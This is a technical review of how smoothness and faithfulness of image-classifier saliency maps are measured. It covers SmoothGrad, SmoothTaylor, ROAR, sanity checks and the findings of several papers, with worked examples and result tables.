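Their perturbation scores cover nearly the whole range that SmoothTaylor reached on this network at any fixed width. The four have the same order by AUTVC as by AUPC, but the size of a difference in AUTVC is a poor guide to the size of the difference in AUPC. The maps at widths of 0.01 and 0.1 differ by only 0.01 in AUTVC but by 2 points in AUPC. The two rankings also disagree once a width of 1 is included, where the maps were much smoother (AUTVC 1.04) but the AUPC was 22.16, worse than at 0.1 or 0.3.

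A fairly smooth map can do well on the perturbation test, but making maps as smooth as possible worsened their scores on DenseNet121. When the noise width was tuned for each image to get the best perturbation score, the AUPC was 19.55 and the AUTVC was 1.14, which is smoother than all but one of the nine fixed settings. Tuning for the smoothest map instead lowered the AUTVC to 0.99 but worsened the AUPC by about 2.6 points, to 22.14. That is worse than the AUPC of IG with 20 noise baselines, whose maps were far rougher.

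The 19.55 may be partly luck, because the test uses random patches and the search kept the lowest score it found. Goh and colleagues report no margins of error, so the smallest differences in the table may be due to chance.

### What SmoothTaylor estimates

Wider noise can hurt a map because it changes what the method estimates. SmoothGrad estimates the slope of a blurred version of the network function. SmoothTaylor's expected score is minus the noise variance times a smoothed second derivative, which measures how much the slope changes near the input. Goh and colleagues do not mention this, but it follows from their formula through integration by parts, because $-\varepsilon\, p(\varepsilon) = \sigma^2 p'(\varepsilon)$ for Gaussian noise with density $p$. For $F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the expected SmoothGrad score is 0.84 at $x = 0.1$ and practically 1 at $x = 0.5$.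 The expected SmoothTaylor score is −0.024 at $x = 0.1$, near the kink at 0, and practically 0 at $x = 0.5$, although the output depends equally on the input at both points.

Sampling error may help such a method do well on a perturbation test. Where the slope is constant, the average over $R$ copies is off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{R}$ times the slope. With 150 copies, that is about 0.008 at $x = 0.5$, and the error would grow in proportion to the slope. Goh and colleagues average absolute values over windows of 225 pixels, so these random errors would give a fair estimate of how steep the function is in each window.

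Sampling error cannot be the whole explanation. If the maps contained only sampling error, taking more copies would shrink every score in them by the same proportion, and rescaling would undo the change. But with noise of 0.5 on DenseNet121, increasing the copies from 10 to 200 lowered the AUTVC from 1.55 to 1.16 and the AUPC from 21.74 to 21.13. So the change in slope seems to carry some information about which regions matter. Either way, Goh and colleagues' results are weak evidence about SmoothGrad, because the two methods converge on different quantities.

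### Two meanings of faithfulness

Papers on smoothing use the word "faithful" in two senses. In the first, a map is faithful if its scores predict what happens when someone removes part of the image. If $x_{\setminus A}$ is the image with region $A$ replaced, high scores in $A$ should go with a large value of

$$S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\setminus A})$$

The perturbation test of Goh and colleagues measures this. In the second sense, a map is faithful if it stays close to the raw gradient, so that

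$$\lVert \hat{M}_c(x) - \nabla S_c(x) \rVert$$

is small. Mehrpanah and colleagues' explanation gap belongs here.

Which of two maps is more faithful can depend on the sense used. In the earlier two-pixel network, SmoothGrad put the pixels in the right order for large changes, so it is more faithful than the raw gradient in the first sense. In the second sense, SmoothGrad has an error of 1.73 and the raw gradient has none. The raw gradient's error in this sense is zero by definition for every network and image, so an experiment isn't needed to show that a smoothed map is less faithful, only to measure how much less.

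Ye and Farnia (2025), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measured this and asked what smoothing gives in return. They define the fidelity error of SmoothGrad as its expected distance from the raw gradient, and prove that it is at most

$$\Lambda\, \sigma \sqrt{m}$$

where $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ depends on the size of the network's weights. This is only an upper limit. For a network that computes a weighted sum, SmoothGrad equals the raw gradient at every noise width and the error is zero. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, though, the distance did grow steadily with the noise.

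They found that smoothing makes maps more stable, in a different sense from the one used so far. Here, a map is stable if it changes little when the network is trained on different images. They prove an upper limit on this change that shrinks as the noise widens. To test the effect, they trained two ResNet50 networks on separate halves of a million ImageNet photographs and compared the two maps of each test image. The raw-gradient maps shared about 57 of their 500 highest-scoring pixels, and the SmoothGrad maps shared about 109. Smoothing also increased the overlap when the two networks had different architectures.

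It is less clear that this agreement is desirable, because two networks with different training may rely on different parts of the same photograph, and then faithful maps should differ. Ye and Farnia accept that the right balance depends on the purpose. They suggest that someone who wants to know why one network misclassified an image should stay close to that network's gradient, while a scientist looking for a pattern in the data should prefer maps that do not depend on chance differences in training. By that reasoning, a doctor checking one diagnosis should also stay close to the gradient.

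### Retraining after removal

Tests of the first kind have a known weakness because the altered images look unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by training new networks on the altered images. They call the test ROAR, for "remove and retrain".

They start with a trained ResNet-50 and compute a map for every training and test image. They replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of each image's pixels with the average colour. Then they train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images. If a method has found the pixels that matter, the new networks should have little left to learn from, so lower accuracy indicates a better method. As controls, they use a random ranking of the pixels and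 an edge filter, neither of which depends on the network.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.5 percent. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the altered images were unlike those the network had been trained on, rather than because they lacked information.

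The table shows accuracy in percent after removing 90 percent of the pixels from photographs of bird species (Birdsnap) and dishes (Food 101).

| Ranking of the pixels | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge filter | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Raw gradient | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| IG | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| SmoothGrad on IG | 64.5 | 82.9 |
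| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 |

SmoothGrad did worse than the raw gradient, which did worse than a random ranking. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points on either collection when the 90 percent of pixels that SmoothGrad scored highest were removed. But squared SmoothGrad, which squares the derivatives of each noisy copy before averaging them, was among the best methods in the study.

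Much of SmoothGrad's failure probably comes from the treatment of negative scores. Hooker and colleagues ranked the plain maps by signed score, so a pixel with a large negative score counts as the least important and stays in the image longest. They also ran the test in reverse, keeping the highest-scoring pixels and removing the rest. On Birdsnap, networks trained on only the top tenth of SmoothGrad's ranking reached 64.6 percent accuracy, and those trained on only the bottom tenth reached 65.0. A random tenth gave about 38. Both ends of the ranking contained many useful pixels, as we would expect if a score's size matters much more than its sign.

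Goh and colleagues use absolute values, so this result does not carry over to their maps. Hooker and colleagues' table of results does not include SmoothGrad with its average squared afterwards, the comparison that would settle the question. They did square the raw gradient, IG and guided backpropagation without averaging, and this made all three slightly better than random. Ignoring the sign is therefore not enough to explain an accuracy of 12 percent.

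The order of squaring and averaging matters as well. Suppose the derivative for one pixel is 5, −5, 5 and −5 in four noisy copies, and for another it is 1 in all four. SmoothGrad scores them 0 and 1, while squared SmoothGrad scores them 25 and 1. In general the average square is the square of the average plus the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[g]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(g)$$

Hooker and colleagues report that for many images the average gradient was much smaller than the average square, which is why squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad (which uses only the variance) gave similar results. The best methods in their test therefore rely mostly on fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages away. A pixel's derivative may change sign too often to indicate a direction, but how much it varies can still indicate that the pixel is in an important region.

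ROAR also has limits because, as Hooker and colleagues point out, it tests different networks from the one that produced the maps. If two parts of a photograph give the same information, removing one may leave the accuracy unchanged, even if the original network relied entirely on that part. The earlier dog detector needed either ears and a muzzle or a tail and paws, so a map that correctly marked the ears and muzzle might score badly.

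### Blurring a map to improve its score

A more serious problem for comparisons of smoothness is that blurring a finished map can improve its ROAR score. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), the proposed method, InputIBA, did slightly worse than Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspected that the other two methods benefited from their smooth maps, so they smoothed the InputIBA maps too, and the difference disappeared.

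Song, Cha and Seo tested this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026) by blurring finished maps for CIFAR-10 images, photographs of house numbers and photographs of birds with a Gaussian filter one pixel wide. The filter used neither the photograph nor the network, yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and in 78 of 81 on a version of ROAD with retraining. The main exception was Grad-CAM, whose maps are already coarse.

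Their objection rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. A calculation that uses only the map cannot add information about the network, even if it improves the score.

They also give an example in which a map scores better after losing all its information about the network. Each image has two pixels, set to 0 or 1 by coin tosses, and the label is the value of the first pixel. Half of the maps mark the first pixel as more important and half mark the second, depending on the network. When the test removes the marked pixel, a new network can still reach 75 percent accuracy, because half of the images keep the first pixel. If every map instead marks the first pixel, whatever the network, the new network can only guess, so its accuracy falls to 50 percent and the score improves.

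The theorem still allows blurring to make a map more accurate. Suppose that the true contributions of four pixels in a row are 4, 4, 0 and 0, and a noisy map gives 7, 1, 1 and −1. Averaging the first two values and the last two gives exactly 4, 4, 0 and 0. The blur added no information about the network, but it brought the values closer to the truth because it correctly treated the pixels in each pair as equally important. A map that scores better after blurring may have improved in this way.

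A comparison without any real maps is harder to explain away. Song and colleagues removed random pixels from bird photographs in one condition and a single random rectangle of the same total area in the other. Neither choice depends on a network, so neither can be more faithful. These are the accuracies after retraining, in percent:

| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
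| Random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| Random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

The rectangle scored far better at every level. This is probably because each pixel in a photograph resembles the ones around it, so a network can learn to do without a missing pixel, but a missing rectangle may include the bird's whole head.

This also complicates the results of Hooker and colleagues, who observed that squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad seemed to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed more widely spread pixels. Song and colleagues found that the total variation of the maps explained 82 to 95 percent of the differences in ROAR accuracy between methods, depending on the data set and the share removed. We cannot determine from this correlation whether smoothness caused the good scores or the better methods also happened to be smoother. Song and colleagues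 recommend reporting total variation next to the ROAR score, which would at least let readers see the problem.

### Tests that remove whole windows

The perturbation test of Goh and colleagues removes windows of 15 by 15 pixels, so it removes solid squares whether the map is rough or smooth. The bias that favors the random rectangle over random pixels therefore cannot arise in the same way.

Averaging scores within each window also removes fine grain. If one map scores every pixel in a window 1, and another alternates between 0 and 2 like a checkerboard, both average about 1. The test then removes the windows in practically the same order and gives the two maps practically the same AUPC, although their AUTVC differs greatly. This may be why averaging IG over 20 baselines smoothed the maps so much but changed the AUPC so little. The test also cannot show whether the grain removed by that smoothing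 was faithful.

A window test can still underrate a map with isolated peaks. Suppose a network relies heavily on one pixel, and an accurate map gives that pixel a score of 10 and its surroundings 0. The average over a 225-pixel window is 10/225, or about 0.04. A faint patch elsewhere, with a score of 0.1 at every pixel, has a higher average, so the test removes the patch first. The map therefore gets a worse result, even though it ranked the decisive pixel first.

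Tests that remove single pixels without retraining tend instead to favor scattered maps. When Muzellec and colleagues tested random maps, scattered scores did better on deletion than smooth blobs, probably because scattered holes disturb a network not trained on them more than one large hole does. So no single correction for smoothness would suit every removal test. Researchers can check whether their own test favors smooth or scattered maps by scoring random maps of different smoothness, as Muzellec and colleagues and Song and colleagues did.

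### Smoothing and location

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, avoided removal altogether. They arranged four photographs of different classes in a 2-by-2 grid, showed the grid to a network and computed the map for one of the classes. The score is the share of the positive attribution that falls on the right photograph:

$$L = \frac{\text{positive attribution in the right quarter}}{\text{positive attribution in the whole grid}}$$

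A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect one scores 1. IG and gradient times input did badly on this test when computed for the input pixels. Their positive attributions were almost as likely to fall on the wrong photographs as on the right one.

Rao and colleagues then blurred the finished maps with filters of various sizes. On VGG11, the scores of both methods improved greatly, and more so with larger filters. With a filter 257 pixels wide on a grid of 448 by 448 pixels, IG did better than Grad-CAM.

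The main cause seems to be that opposite signs cancel. If the right photograph has scores of 5, −4, 5 and −4, and a wrong one has 4, −5, 4 and −5, the right photograph has 10 of the 18 units of positive attribution, or 56 percent. Averaging neighbouring pairs changes all its scores to 0.5 and all those of the wrong photograph to −0.5, so the right photograph's share rises to 100 percent. Blurring makes it easier to see which region supports the class on balance, though the original scores already contained that information. Blurring would not have this effect on a map of absolute values, like those of Goh and colleagues, because the signs are already gone.

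On ResNet18, blurring again helped IG but did not systematically improve gradient times input. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which ResNet18 has and their VGG11 lacked. Batch normalization centres each layer's values on zero, which can scramble the signs of the contributions. When the researchers repeated the test on a VGG11 with batch normalization, blurring no longer improved gradient times input.

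The size of the filter limits what the result means for ordinary maps. A map smoothed with a filter wider than one of the four photographs can show which quarter of the grid matters, but not which part of a bird. The test also relies on the network finding its evidence in the correct quarter. Rao and colleagues show a grid with two breeds of dog, where features of one dog influence the score for the other, so a map that marks both may be correct.

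They removed this doubt with a second test, DiFull, which processes the four photographs separately and gives each its own classifier, so the other three cannot influence that classifier's output. Any nonzero score outside the right quarter is certainly wrong. The unblurred IG and gradient-times-input maps were almost perfect, because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero. Blurring made them slightly worse by spreading scores across the borders between the photographs.

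So smoothing helped a great deal when researchers had to assume the right answer, but did slight harm when they knew it. The second test is quite easy for gradients, though, because it only checks that they assign no importance to pixels with no connection to the output. It can't show which of the connected pixels matter.

### Networks with known reasoning

For a stricter test, researchers need a network whose reasoning they know. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, trained networks on small black images with up to three white objects: a letter, a large box and a small box. The labels followed a rule, such as "1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0". They checked on new images that adding or removing each object affected the network's output as the rule implied. A correct map had to mark the objects in the rule and leave out the rest.

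They tested ten methods, including the raw gradient and SmoothGrad, and measured the overlap between the marked area and the right objects. They counted an overlap above 0.5 as correct. When the rule involved a single object, most methods did reasonably well on average. When it involved several, none of the ten reached the threshold on average, and all of them sometimes marked objects that the network ignored. Smoothing therefore did not bring the gradient up to the threshold in the harder cases. Since both the raw gradient and SmoothGrad fell short, this result does not show which was closer to the truth.

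Object size would affect the overlap for any blurred map. The small box measures 4 by 4 pixels. If a blur spreads the marked area by one pixel on every side, the area grows from 16 pixels to 36, and the overlap is 16/36, or 0.44, even though the map is centred on the right object. The same blur leaves an overlap of 0.69 for the large box, which measures 10 by 10.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, argue that designing the data is not enough, because a network may learn a different rule that gives the same answers. In one experiment, a network reached 100 percent accuracy while ignoring the objects in the centre of the image, which were supposed to matter. They therefore set their networks' weights by hand. Their main network finds the most common colour among several coloured patches by detecting each colour and counting its pixels. Every pixel of a given colour has the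 same effect, so the correct map is flat within each patch and changes sharply at its edges.

On this network, some roughness is an error. DeepSHAP, a method based on Shapley values, found the coloured patches but gave neighbouring pixels of similar colour both positive and negative scores. A map with less variation inside the patches would have been more accurate. But Zhang and colleagues chose a task in which neighbouring pixels matter equally, as people who favour smooth maps assume they do in photographs generally. For a network that detected isolated pixels, the correct map would be rough.

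The network's design also implies that SmoothGrad would fail here. The detector for a colour responds only if the red, green and blue values together are less than one level away from the target, on a scale from 0 to 255. SmoothGrad's usual noise has a width of at least 10 percent of the range, or about 25 levels. A noisy pixel has roughly one chance in 200,000 of staying close enough, so with 50 copies almost every pixel would get a score of zero. Real networks tolerate small changes of colour much better, but how much better varies, so a noise width that removes only grain from one network's map may remove part of the correct attribution from another's.

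## Whether a map can be smooth and say nothing about the network

A map that gives every pixel the same score has a total variation of zero, whatever network it is meant to explain. Goh and colleagues' procedure would not return a score for this map, but only because rescaling divides by the difference between the highest and lowest values, which is zero here. It would return a score for a slightly less uniform map.

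Suppose someone draws a soft blob without using the network and makes it the map for every image. Each score is the product of a row factor and a column factor, which both fall in a straight line from 1 in the middle of the image to 0 at the border. On a map of 224 by 224 pixels, after clipping and rescaling, the ATV is about 0.01, compared with 0.66 for random values. The AUTVC is roughly 0.17, so the blob would beat every method tested in Goh and colleagues' experiments, where the smoothest maps averaged 0.85.

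### Stability has the same weakness

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, found a parallel problem with stability. They measure it by max-sensitivity, the largest change in the map when the input moves by at most $r$:

$$\max_{\lVert y - x \rVert \le r} \lVert M(y) - M(x) \rVert$$

This measure is unrelated to the axiom of sensitivity. Its lowest possible value is zero, which an explanation reaches by returning the same scores for every input. The blob is therefore perfectly stable too, as is any other fixed picture, however rough.

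Yeh and colleagues avoid this by pairing max-sensitivity with infidelity, which, as described earlier, measures how poorly the scores predict changes in the output. For the network $F = 3x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), setting the first input to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting the second to zero lowers it by 1. If infidelity is computed from these two changes, the map (3, 1) predicts both correctly and has an infidelity of 0. The map (2, 2) is wrong by 1 each time, so its infidelity is 1. Max-sensitivity could not distinguish a method that returned (2, 2) everywhere from one that returned the correct map, because for this network the correct map is also the same everywhere.

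They obtained these results on ImageNet (lower is better in both columns). All the maps include multiplication by the difference between the image and the baseline.

| Method | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| IG | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 1.09 | 0.15 |
| Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 0.41 | 0.15 |
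| Square removal | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Square removal, the paper's own method, computes the scores that minimise infidelity when square patches are removed from the image. It has the lowest infidelity by construction, but ranking the methods in the table by stability alone would put it last.

The table also shows that SmoothGrad improved both scores or left them unchanged for every method, as it did on two smaller image collections. Yeh and colleagues prove that this happens when, broadly, the network's response to a perturbation varies little between nearby inputs, while the map's errors in predicting that response vary enough to cancel out. But on ImageNet, SmoothGrad roughly halved the max-sensitivity and reduced infidelity by at most 0.01, so a large gain in stability came with almost no gain in faithfulness.

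### Replacing the trained weights

If a map describes what a network has learned, erasing that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random values and computed the map again. They then repeated this for each layer below until no trained weights remained, which took 17 steps for the Inception v3 network. At every step they compared the new map with the original by rank correlation and two measures of visual similarity.

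A second test still trains the network, but on images whose labels have been shuffled, until it has memorised more than 95 percent of those labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same map as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map could not have explained how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed practically the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps from the two failing methods with the output of an edge detector and found them strikingly similar. Someone who sees the outline of a bird in such a map may take it for evidence that the network recognised the bird.

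For IG and gradient times input, the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the absolute values still showed the shape of the bird. The shape remained because both methods multiply by the pixel values. Suppose a row of pixels through a handwritten digit has the values 0, 1, 1 and 0, and an untrained network has the random gradient (0.8, −0.5, 0.3, −0.9). The product is (0, −0.5, 0.3, 0), which has random signs but is nonzero only where the digit is.

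Yeh and colleagues compared attribution maps from a ResNet-50 before and after randomising only its last layer. For IG, the correlation between the two maps was 0.18 with signs and 0.61 without. For the gradient with SmoothGrad, it was 0.10 with signs and 0.62 without. Goh and colleagues take absolute values before measuring smoothness, which discards the signs that most clearly distinguished the trained network from the randomised one in these tests.

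### How guided backpropagation redraws the photograph

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why guided backpropagation produces clean outlines. They start with a network with one layer of small random filters. A filter responds to a patch of the photograph only if the two point in broadly the same direction, so the sum of the responding filters looks like the patch. In the raw gradient, these filters mostly cancel because the next layer gives some of them positive weights and others negative weights. Guided backpropagation sets the negative contributions to zero, so the remaining filters add up to an image that resembles the photograph.

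For example, suppose a patch of two pixels has the values (1, 0) and four filters respond to it. Two of the filters are (1, 1) and two are (1, −1), and each pair has one filter with weight +1 and one with weight −1. The raw gradient is the weighted sum of all four filters, which is (0, 0). Guided backpropagation keeps only the two with positive weights, and their sum is (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness.

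Nie and colleagues prove that with enough filters the map approximates the input image, whichever class it is supposed to explain. About a thousand colour filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough to keep the error below 0.1. The filters must be small. When every unit was connected to the whole image, 70,000 hidden units approximated the image less well than 64 filters did.

In a trained network the recovery is only partial. The filters respond to certain patches, such as those with edges, so plain background disappears. The map therefore depends on the network to some extent, but it shows which patches pass the filters and hardly distinguishes those that count towards the class. In a trained VGG-16, the maps for two randomly chosen classes were almost identical. When an adversarial change to a photograph of a panda made the network classify it as "busby", the raw gradient's map changed greatly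 but the guided backpropagation map barely did. For the photograph of a monkey with a spoon, we would expect nearly the same map for "monkey" as for "spoon".

Guided backpropagation produces maps that look clean but aren't consistently smoother than raw gradient maps. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured less grain in them than in the raw gradient on one network and more on another.

### Objections to the randomisation test

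Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the result of a sanity check can depend more on the task than on the method. A standard picture of a handwritten digit has nothing to highlight except the digit, so a map of an untrained network may highlight it, and a correct map of the trained network should too. The two maps then look alike even if the method works well.

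Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks where the correct map should differ from an untrained network's map. In one, each image combined two small photographs from different groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both photographs for the untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. The raw gradient also passed, so they see no reason in this test to prefer either method. They still accept that an explanation must depend on the model.

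Their result is compatible with Nie and colleagues' theory if the filters stopped responding to the baboon as a result of training. In that case, guided backpropagation can show what the filters have learned to filter out. It would be less useful for a network trained on a thousand classes, whose filters have to respond to the baboon as well.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raise two other objections. The first is that the test favours noise. One of its similarity measures, SSIM, includes the covariance between the maps from before and after randomisation, which is close to zero for two independent sets of random numbers. A method that returned new random numbers each time would therefore get almost the best score possible. This gives noisy gradients an advantage over cleaner maps, whereas a smoothness score has the opposite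 bias. Smoothness ranks the blob first and random numbers last, but only the random numbers pass the randomisation test.

The second objection is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, so a correct map must leave the lake dark both before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose one activation is three times as large as another, and the larger one's random weight is positive. The smaller one then contributes more only about 10 percent of the time. In a ResNet-34, skip connections carried so much of the signal past a randomised layer that the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. A faithful map should change little in such a case, so a method could improve its result on the test by becoming less faithful.

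Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, and never to rank the methods that pass. Some papers still draw stronger conclusions from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports low correlations for its maps after randomisation and infers that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses. Low correlations don't show this, because random numbers would produce them too.

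### Complexity before and after randomisation

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) proposed two repairs, which *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops further. One averages the maps of several slightly altered inputs before the comparison, to reduce the effect of noise. The other replaces the comparison between maps with a different score, the increase in the map's complexity after all the trained network's weights are randomised. The measure of complexity is a discrete entropy, like the entropy of grey levels described earlier.

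This treats empty maps very differently than a reward for simple maps does. The table below gives the entropy, in bits, of 4 by 4 pixel maps from four methods. In the third row, the trained network's map has ones in the left half and zeros in the right half, and the random network's map has 16 different values.

| Map | Trained network | Random network | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |
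| Fixed blob | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Left half when trained, irregular when random | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| New random numbers each time | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The uniform map would score best if low complexity were the goal, but it scores zero on the increase from training, because the subtraction removes whatever the map would have shown without training. The random numbers score zero for the same reason, so this version also answers Binder and colleagues' objection about noise.

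We could subtract total variation in the same way, but the difference might be small, because Muzellec and colleagues found about as much grain in the gradients of an untrained ResNet50 as in those of a trained one. An increase also doesn't prove that the maps are accurate. If a method mirrored every map from left to right, each map's entropy would stay the same and so would the increase, but the scores would be on the wrong pixels.

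### Choosing settings for smoothness

Most methods have settings that affect how smooth their maps are, such as the width of the noise, so a researcher can improve the smoothness score without changing the network or learning anything new about it. Goh and colleagues explain that when the noise is very narrow, all the noisy copies stay in the same linear piece of the network function, where the gradient is constant. Averaging then cannot remove the fluctuation between pieces. On DenseNet121, a width of 0.0001 gave an AUTVC of 1.79, the roughest result in their experiments.

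Very wide noise causes a different problem, because it obscures the photograph. For a single ReLU unit, the raw gradient is 1 at an input of 1 and 0 at an input of −1, but SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 10$ gives 0.54 and 0.46. The score then hardly depends on the input.

When Goh and colleagues searched for the width with the lowest AUTVC, they did not check whether the map still matched the network. The resulting maps were the smoothest but did worse on the perturbation test, as described in the previous section.

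Blurring the finished map is an even simpler way to make it smooth. A wide blur works even if the map is then rescaled to the full range from 0 to 1, because rescaling stretches the remaining contrast but does not bring back the rises and falls that the blur removed.

Resolution has a similar effect. If we fill a 14 by 14 grid, like Grad-CAM's, with random numbers and enlarge it to 224 by 224 pixels, the resulting map has an ATV of about 0.03. This is roughly a twentieth of the value for random numbers at full resolution, although neither map contains any information about the network. The coarser scales of the AUTVC, which are meant to expose blotches of this size, raise the score to roughly 0.5, but that is still better than the 0.85 of the smoothest maps Goh and colleagues obtained. Comparing the smoothness of coarse and pixel-level methods therefore mostly measures the size of the grid.

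### Whether a second score is enough

Goh and colleagues' evaluation would also apply the perturbation test to each of these empty maps. The uniform map and the enlarged random grid should fail it, since neither ranks the regions by their effect on the output.

The blob is harder to rule out. It removes regions from the centre outwards, and the main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually near the centre, so we expect the blob to do better than chance even though it is the same for every network. We don't know how much better, because Goh and colleagues did not compare against any map of this kind.

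Guided backpropagation is a more realistic challenge to pairing a smoothness measure with a faithfulness measure, because it gives almost the same map for every class but can do well on both. When Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with blurred copies, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the raw gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. In the table from Yeh and colleagues, guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad had the lowest max-sensitivity of all and a lower infidelity than any version of the gradient or integrated gradients.

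These results may be correct, because the network usually relies on the main object, guided backpropagation redraws that object's edges, and removing those edges lowers the output. But removing the edges shown in a drawing of the object made without the network might also lower the output. A doctor who wants to know why a network preferred one diagnosis to another would learn little from a map that looks the same for both.

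Yeh and colleagues also tested whether people could learn something specific from the maps. They made images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network to use only the picture and another to use only the caption. Sixteen people had to say which half a network relied on.

| Map | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
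| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| IG | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map with the lowest possible infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

SmoothGrad was noticeably more faithful than the raw gradient by this measure, but participants did no better than guessing with either. The last map helped because Yeh and colleagues defined its infidelity by removing one half of the image or the other, which was what participants had to judge. With only 32 answers for each kind of map, the small differences between the first three maps mean little.

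A pair of scores is therefore more informative if researchers also compute both scores for maps that cannot depend on the network, such as the blob or the output of an edge detector. If a method's perturbation score is no better than the blob's, its smoothness is no reason to prefer it. Researchers can also compute the method's map for a second class, which takes one more backward pass for a gradient map and would expose the main weakness of guided backpropagation.

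## Whether people mistake simple maps for accurate ones

A smooth map that contains no information about the network does harm mainly when readers mistake it for an accurate one. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that people can tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, and Goh and colleagues suspect that people favour simple maps even when the network is complicated. If they are right, a doctor may trust a map because it looks tidy, and researchers may adopt the method that produced it for the same reason.

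### Descriptive and persuasive explanations

*The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (Herman, 2017) distinguishes two strategies for producing explanations. A descriptive strategy aims for the closest match to the model that the explanation's format allows. A persuasive strategy gives up some of that match to suit the reader, for example by leaving out detail or agreeing with what the reader already believes. Herman lists limiting complexity among the most common ways to make an explanation persuasive.

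The format can include a size limit, such as decision trees less than ten levels deep. The most accurate tree within that limit is still descriptive, although a deeper one would match the model better. By the same reasoning, a map of 14 by 14 cells would be descriptive if it were the most accurate possible at that resolution. Blurring a finished map because readers like the result would make it persuasive.

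Herman worries mainly about researchers choosing methods by human approval. Suppose approval is the average of a map's faithfulness and its tidiness, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Method A has 0.8 for faithfulness and 0.4 for tidiness, and method B has 0.6 and 0.9. A averages 0.6 and B averages 0.75, so researchers choose B although it is less faithful. Journals then publish B, and later researchers build on it. Herman argues that repeated selection of this kind would fit explanations more and more closely to human preferences, and that researchers might not know which features had led people to approve. Herman's position paper has no data, so it shows how the bias could arise but not how large it is.

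A smoothness score removes people from the evaluation but may keep their preference for simple maps. It cannot, however, reproduce their expectation that the network relies on the object. In a photo of a dog, a smooth patch gets the same score over the sky as over the dog, while most people would presumably find the patch over the dog more convincing.

### Preferences for fewer causes

Much of the psychology research on simplicity concerns verbal explanations. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and Probability in Causal Explanation*, asked people whether an imaginary alien's two symptoms came from a single disease or from two diseases that each caused one symptom. People tended to prefer the single disease and needed disproportionately strong evidence to favour two.

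Suppose the single disease affects 1 alien in 1,000, and the other two each affect 1 in 20, independently of each other. Then 1 alien in 400 has both, so the two-disease explanation is 2.5 times as likely. Someone who still chooses the single disease is treating simplicity as evidence.

But people don't always prefer fewer causes. Zemla, Sloman and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Everyday Explanations*, collected explanations people had written online, many on a Reddit forum for simple answers. Simplicity did not predict high ratings from readers, who preferred explanations with more causes. The researchers suggest that people want enough causes to make the outcome seem inevitable.

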